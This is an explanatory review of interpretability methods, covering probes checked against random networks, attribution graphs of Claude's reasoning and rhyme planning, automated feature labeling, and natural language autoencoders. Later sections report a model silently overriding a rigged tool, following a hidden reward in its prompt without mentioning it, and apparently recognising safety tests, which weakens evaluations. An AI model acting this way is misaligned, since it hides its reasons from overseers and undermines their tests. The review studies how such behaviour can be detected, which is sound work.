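Researchers often test whether a network represents a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how easily this can mislead. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They looked for correlations between the main patterns in these averages and whether the review was positive or negative. Many correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, because the researchers deliberately made no correction for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment more accurately than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing.

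A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, as it would have for the salmon. It doesn't solve the problem with the probe, whose accuracy can be far above chance. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks. With B = 100, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if no random network matches the trained one. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even 20 random networks can be enough to get below that threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

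In a larger experiment with 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. An average of random word vectors still carries information about which words occur, and words like "superb" and "dull" reveal a lot about a review. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the individual words, so finding it there isn't evidence that those layers computed it.

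The paper also re-examines the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The researchers kept the model's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and were clearly ahead by the end. Training the layers therefore adds something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

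A control rules out different explanations depending on what researchers randomise. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained token vectors isolates the layers' contribution, while randomising everything also removes what the model has learned about individual words. Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on that block, and shuffling the labels tests whether it depends on the link between inputs and answers. If researchers report only that a result "beat a random baseline", readers can't tell which explanation it rules out.

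### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability research into four kinds, and a randomised control detects some of them better than others.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on missing statistical corrections. | A random BERT seems to track sentiment. |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly. | One short phrase has to describe a neuron with several unrelated roles. |
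| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Two different circuits account for the same behaviour. |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and report another. | A probe can read sentiment, so the network is said to compute it. |

An untrained-network control exposes missing statistical corrections, because an analysis that finds patterns in noise will also find them in a random network. It is less useful against other estimation errors. If a feature's score changes with each new sample of passages, as van der Ben and colleagues found, researchers will notice only if they repeat the measurement on the trained model.

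Controls are most useful for catching claims that don't match their evidence. The film-review probes seemed to show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but the comparison with random networks removed the support for that claim. A result can also pass the control and still not support the researcher's conclusion. Parts of speech are easier to read from BERT's middle layers than from random layers, so training made a difference there. This is evidence for a content claim, that the layers represent parts of speech, but not for a use claim, that BERT relies on this information.

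Controls can also miss misspecification. If an explanation accounts for 40% of a trained unit's behaviour and only 5% of a random unit's, it passes the control easily but leaves 60% of the trained unit's behaviour unexplained. Researchers would see this if they also reported how much their best explanation leaves out, as the paper recommends.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the most serious of the four problems. If two incompatible explanations both fit the trained network far better than they fit any random network, both pass the test, and adding more random networks will not help to choose between them.

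## How does a circuit become an account of steps in reasoning?

A circuit links internal parts in an order, so a description of one can read like a train of thought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) contains the best-known example. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have done the same internally, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

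### From the Dallas prompt to a diagram

Because many of the model's neurons respond to unrelated things, Lindsey and colleagues instead traced a "replacement model", in which a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, takes over the work of the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output instead of rebuilding its own input. This one had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers added "error nodes", which make up the difference from the original model and have no interpretation. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and kept them fixed. The graph therefore can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

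Software then calculates how much each active feature directly adds to each later feature and to the output. The calculation has the same form as input times gradient:

edge from A to B = activation of A × rate at which B rises with A

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 2. These values are exact as long as the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps stay fixed (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*).

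The features and edges form an attribution graph. It is too large to read, so researchers prune whatever contributes little to the output. They look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a short label, and group features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes. In the finished Dallas diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". This takes a lot of work, and the blog post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating a Dallas graph by hand.

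People make decisions at every stage, and the final sentence depends on all of them.

| Decision | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Which prompt and output to trace | The graph accounts for "Austin" after this wording only. |
| What to use as nodes | Transcoder features and neurons give different graphs. |
| How much to prune | In graphs of a small Gemma model, one threshold left 40 to 80 nodes and a looser one about 585. |
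| Which features to group | "Texas" can be a step of its own or part of a group for southern states. |
| What to call each group | Lindsey and colleagues describe their feature labels as "very rough interpretations". |
| Which verb to use for an arrow | The arrow means "increases", but a writer may choose "recalls" or "infers". |

### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. They settled their labels and groups before seeing the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened but the "Texas" features did not. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model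 continue with something other than a capital.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers held activations at set values up to a chosen layer, and within those layers the effects had to match the graph's direct effects. The effects could differ in later layers, and an indirect path in the graph might not exist in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

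They got that evidence by replacing the features for one state with those for another. They first traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features in place of the "Texas" ones. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features for some places that aren't American states had to be activated more strongly.

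This is good evidence for a use claim, because random damage to the network might stop it from answering "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers had put in.

Arora and colleagues describe the mechanism as "first, the model recalls the state which contains the city". "First" is fair because the "Texas" features depend on "Dallas" and in turn affect the answer, although all of this happens in a single pass through the network, before any word comes out. "Recalls" is harmless if it means only that one group of features activates another. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operates alongside the two steps, but a reader of this description may wrongly conclude that the model gets to Austin only by way of Texas.

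### The rhyme chosen in advance

The claim that a language model "plans" its rhymes rests on a finding in the same paper. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that starts with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it got to the end of the line.

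Several interventions suggest that the model uses these features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" led to the line "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem. They repeated this at each position in the text, but only the change at the newline had an effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

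There is therefore good evidence that the model had a rhyme ready before it wrote the line in the carrot poem, but not that it plans its rhymes in general. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure measures how the model responds when someone forces a word on it, and it might respond the same way in poems where it had planned nothing. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

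### Planning in other models

Researchers have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is met when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is met when the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", if the model already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and this leads it to write "Austin" later, that is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" next anyway.

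By this standard, planning over one or two words is fairly easy to find. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When Hanna and Ameisen blocked the effects that pass through other features, the interventions became much weaker, so the "accountant" features seem to promote "an" through features for "say an" rather than directly.

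Rhymes require looking further ahead, and the results depend on the model and the test. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information present at the newline from information the model uses there. Using probes trained to predict the coming rhyme word, they found that in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the newline carried clearly more information about that word than the first word of the new line did. They then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

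Someone with only the probe results could have concluded that all three of the largest models plan at the newline. For two of them, that would have mistaken evidence that the model contains certain information for evidence that it uses that information.

Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion, that planning is a "universal mechanism" present even in models with a billion weights. They calculated the average difference between the activations for two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at the end of the first line. In nearly all of their 23 models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. But in most models it worked well only at the last word, which is much like changing the word the model has to rhyme with. The newline clearly mattered only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

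To test whether the earlier words in a line are chosen to lead to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had each model fill in the final word again. Every model returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance, and steering shifted this as well. Hanna and Ameisen found no such planning in Qwen3 couplets. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, the words it wrote before the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. However, they left the first line in place, so the model could look up the rhyme whatever the words in between. Their circuit for couplets describes such a lookup. Near the end of the second line, features for "near end of line" make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

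A model that tracks the sound "-ight" and favours words that fit it is preparing for a rhyme in some sense, but it may not have picked "night". Claude's "rabbit" features, by contrast, represented a particular word. The verb "plans" can describe either case, so a reader can't tell from it which one the researchers found.

Two studies of small models found no sign that the models choose a rhyme in advance. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, which suggests improvisation. The same model does sometimes plan when it writes code. In a task that required sorting pairs by their second element, a feature for the index "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing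 that feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the index. Of 60 programming tasks the model solved, the method detected planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the others.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the newline result in four models with up to 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin added a rhyme word's feature at the newline, one Gemma model opened the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't follow. Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire activation in every layer with that from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change.

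Jacopin also repeated the test of each position with randomly chosen features. These too had their greatest effect at a single position, the last one before the output, where any added direction has the most direct influence on the next word. A sharp peak at one position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The last position's direct influence doesn't explain the result for Claude, though, because that peak was a line before the rhyme. Jacopin says the findings limit where the original result applies but don't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

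### Automating the groups and labels

Annotating one attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Two recent systems automate this work.

The first is ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, which works on neurons. It traces the sum of the model's five highest output scores and keeps every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of this total. It then compares the neurons' attribution profiles, which record the earlier tokens that each neuron depends on and the outputs that it promotes. For each prompt, it combines the two kinds of similarity with a harmonic mean:

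similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of the neurons' inputs and b is the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. If two neurons respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but have different effects (b = 0.1), an ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18, so such neurons tend to end up in different groups. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, but a person chooses how many, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

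An explainer model then describes what activates each group and what the group promotes. ADAG scores these descriptions by simulation, using attribution scores instead of activations, and keeps the best. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: ADAG | Effects: expert | Effects: ADAG |
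|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

ADAG's descriptions matched the expert's on inputs and did better on effects. The comparison favours ADAG somewhat, because it could write 20 descriptions of each group and keep the one with the highest score.

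Arora and colleagues also switched off groups of neurons that ADAG had formed automatically. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%, as if the step from state to capital had been removed. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so either the model has other routes to it or some of the relevant neurons were in other groups.

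A test on harmful medical advice gives clearer evidence that the labels can mislead. In the prompt, a user calls the model's earlier advice "ridiculous" and asks about five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests it would. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. One possible reason is that the labels describe a group's effect on the first word of the answer, while the test judged the whole answer. Whatever the reason, an engineer who relied on the labels alone to make the model safer could have made it give harmful advice more often.

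The second system, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, is simpler. The language model GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature, then uses the descriptions to sort the features into named groups. This costs between 3 and 61 cents per graph. The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group.

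| Groups made by | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

These scores measure whether the members of a group have something in common that a short description can capture, not whether the group acts as one step in the computation. GPT-5 mini forms the groups without being given the connections between features.

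The researchers then tried the system on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Of the other three, two had the relevant features in the graph but the system missed them, and one didn't have them. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the 97 groups were more than plausible names. But GPT-5 mini also had the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could guess from those that there should be a "Texas" group.

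The labeling did worse on arithmetic, where a reader's guess about the steps is less likely to be right. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Labeling a group "addition" would be accurate but wouldn't show these two paths. The researchers report that their labels for arithmetic in Gemma were too coarse to capture its known structure.

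Automation also makes it easy to produce new stories. The same researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out ten for them to review. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a typical name for a branch of a river, so the river features may simply have helped to produce "Fork". One could begin to distinguish these explanations by suppressing the river features and checking whether "River" disappears while "Fork" remains.

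### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass an intervention test. Suppose a small network has to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. One part of the network checks that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Another part checks whether only the left switch is on or only the right one is. The network outputs 1 if either part's check succeeds.

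If one researcher removes the first part and another removes the second, each will find that the remaining part solves the task on its own. Interventions can support both findings. With both switches off, forcing on either the "at least one" unit or the "only the left" unit makes the network output 1. Each researcher could publish a tested account of how the network solves the task, and the two accounts would describe different steps.

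*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It cites exhaustive searches of toy models by Méloux and colleagues (2025), which found many incompatible explanations of a single behaviour, even in random networks. It recommends more targeted interventions. In the example, a researcher who tested both parts would find that neither account is complete. The Sacramento result is limited in the same way, since it shows that the "Texas" features can control the answer but not that nothing else does.

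In large models, the choice of method also affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the units whose attribution scores ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 examples. They did this with two attribution methods, using either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons as the units.

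They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the task. For specificity, they removed circuits and compared the loss of accuracy:

specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing other tasks' circuits

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is only 5 points.

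| Units | Consistency (median, two methods) | Specificity gap (two methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components varied little from one example to the next, mostly because they contained parts that the model needs for every task. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. In a preliminary test on one model, circuits of autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neurons.

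The two attribution methods often disagreed about the same task. Their component circuits for one task overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. So a reader who is told that certain parts make up "the circuit for addition" also needs to know which method the researchers used.

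A model may follow the same procedure on different prompts even when the neurons involved vary. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same shape, although one contains features for Texas and the other contains features for California. A general claim such as "the model first finds the state, then its capital" depends on this shared shape, which is apparent only after someone has decided to label both groups of features "state".

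## Can a model translate activations into prose, and is the prose true?

Labeling features or tracing circuits takes many steps before a researcher can write a sentence about a model. Researchers have also trained language models to do this in one step, taking an activation as input and producing text about it. The text can be very specific, for instance that the model represents its user as probably a native speaker of Russian. But because a language model writes the text, it can be convincing whether or not the activation supports it.

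### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They wrote a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", put a few placeholder tokens in front of it, and added the activations to the oracle's own at those positions:

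h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation under study, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any source have a similar influence. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

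Researchers tested the oracle on models that others had trained to keep a secret. In the game of Taboo, for example, a model gives hints about a word such as "tree" without ever using it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, and the oracle's training included no models of this kind. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guesses wrongly, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

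The question can also shape the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers put the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the last one. In either order, the question still assumes that the model has a belief on the matter.

### A round trip through text

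In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no questions or known answers. It trains two language models together, both made from the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from these paragraphs alone. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses English text instead of the usual internal code.

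Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, it writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

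The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

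A plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it had not been trained on such input. The researchers first trained both halves on summaries as a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each one. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

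### What the loss rewards

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". But the training loss measures how closely the activation reconstructed from the text matches the original, not whether the text is true. Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from a true description and (0.6, 0.8) from a false one. The error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for the true description and 0 for the false one, so training favours the false one. This can happen whenever the reconstructor has learned to associate false wording with the right activation.

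Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require readable text. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. Two things keep the explanations readable: the warm start, and a penalty for moving too far from the style the verbaliser learned during the warm start.

A true description can also fail to lower the loss. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. Without a description, a reconstructor that always answers "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor still has to choose between right and left. Its squared error is 0 half the time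 and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor both the text and a noisy version of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy version could mean either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right", so the verbaliser gets credit for including that word.

### Replies in Russian and a rigged tool

Since the score can't show that an explanation is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the reply was still in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a reply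 in a different language, the explanations referred to that language long before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Because this discovery doesn't depend on the NLA being right, it is good evidence that the explanations had picked up something real. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' fuller account, in which the model becomes "fixated" on the idea that the user is really a Russian speaker. A model trained on such data might only have learned that certain phrasings go with Russian replies.

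In the second case, the user asked Claude to work out a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, Claude had already calculated 491 and relied on that number instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result.

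The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The graph shows where the number came from but doesn't test that interpretation.

### Editing the explanation

An NLA also allows a researcher to intervene by rewriting a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, where the explanations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

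Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned rhyme.

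The researchers point out a weakness in this test. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may just have made "mouse" more likely, regardless of any planning.

Their next experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Claude usually gives an even number, such as 42. It never mentions the reward, but the NLA's explanations do. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, averaged the resulting vectors and added them at a single token of the system prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't favour any particular number, so the model must have combined the new information with the rest of the prompt.

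Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's "latent belief" about its situation. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the state altered by such interventions need not be a belief. The model may simply respond as if the prompt had stated that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

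### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results mean less if a model recognises the tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and didn't say it suspected a test, but the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

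Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test.

First they compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. In ten evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, two (4%) counted as aware. Next they steered the model with a vector computed from prompts that either did or didn't state that it was being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice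 chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

All three results fit the belief the researchers had in mind, but Šekrst and Geld object that they also fit other states. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had apparently responded to testing as a subject. The steering result has a similar weakness, since the vector came from a prompt about testing and the verbaliser may just have described that subject.

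The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare conditions, not as a probability. It can also miss obvious awareness. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion in more responses than the NLA detected, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even explanations for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model believed the scenario was real just because the explanations don't mention suspicion.

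### False details

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the explanations into separate claims and checked each one against the text.

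Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and trust recurring claims more. But a substantial share of claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training.

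They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting a false claim related to the subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. That difference shouldn't exist if the score measures truth, but it makes sense if the score measures how close the wording brings the reconstructor to the right activation.

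Lek and colleagues examined the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text stated that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The explanations were still very informative, since a language model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The table compares the released NLAs for two of the models with the researchers' own versions.

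| NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, released by Anthropic | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained with the same method | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, released by Anthropic | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, retrained with the same method | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |

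These percentages measure whether the text supports a claim, not whether the activation does. After the first line of the carrot couplet, the claim "the next line will end in 'rabbit'" would count as unsupported because the word hasn't appeared yet. Unlike the invented names, though, that claim may be true of the activation.

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's method, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat. The two studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Neither found that training makes the explanations more truthful. Lek and colleagues also report from earlier work that NLAs warm-started with different summaries can reconstruct activations about equally well even though some give much less plausible explanations. In that work, plausibility also declined during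 training in NLAs that started from normal summaries.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested why false details survive by changing each of 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's explanations to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a check the method detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activations. Still, paraphrasing an explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general meaning, and the verbaliser is hardly penalised for a wrong name. Separate probes also had much more trouble recovering specific facts from the activations than recovering the general subject, so the activations may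 not have contained the right name.

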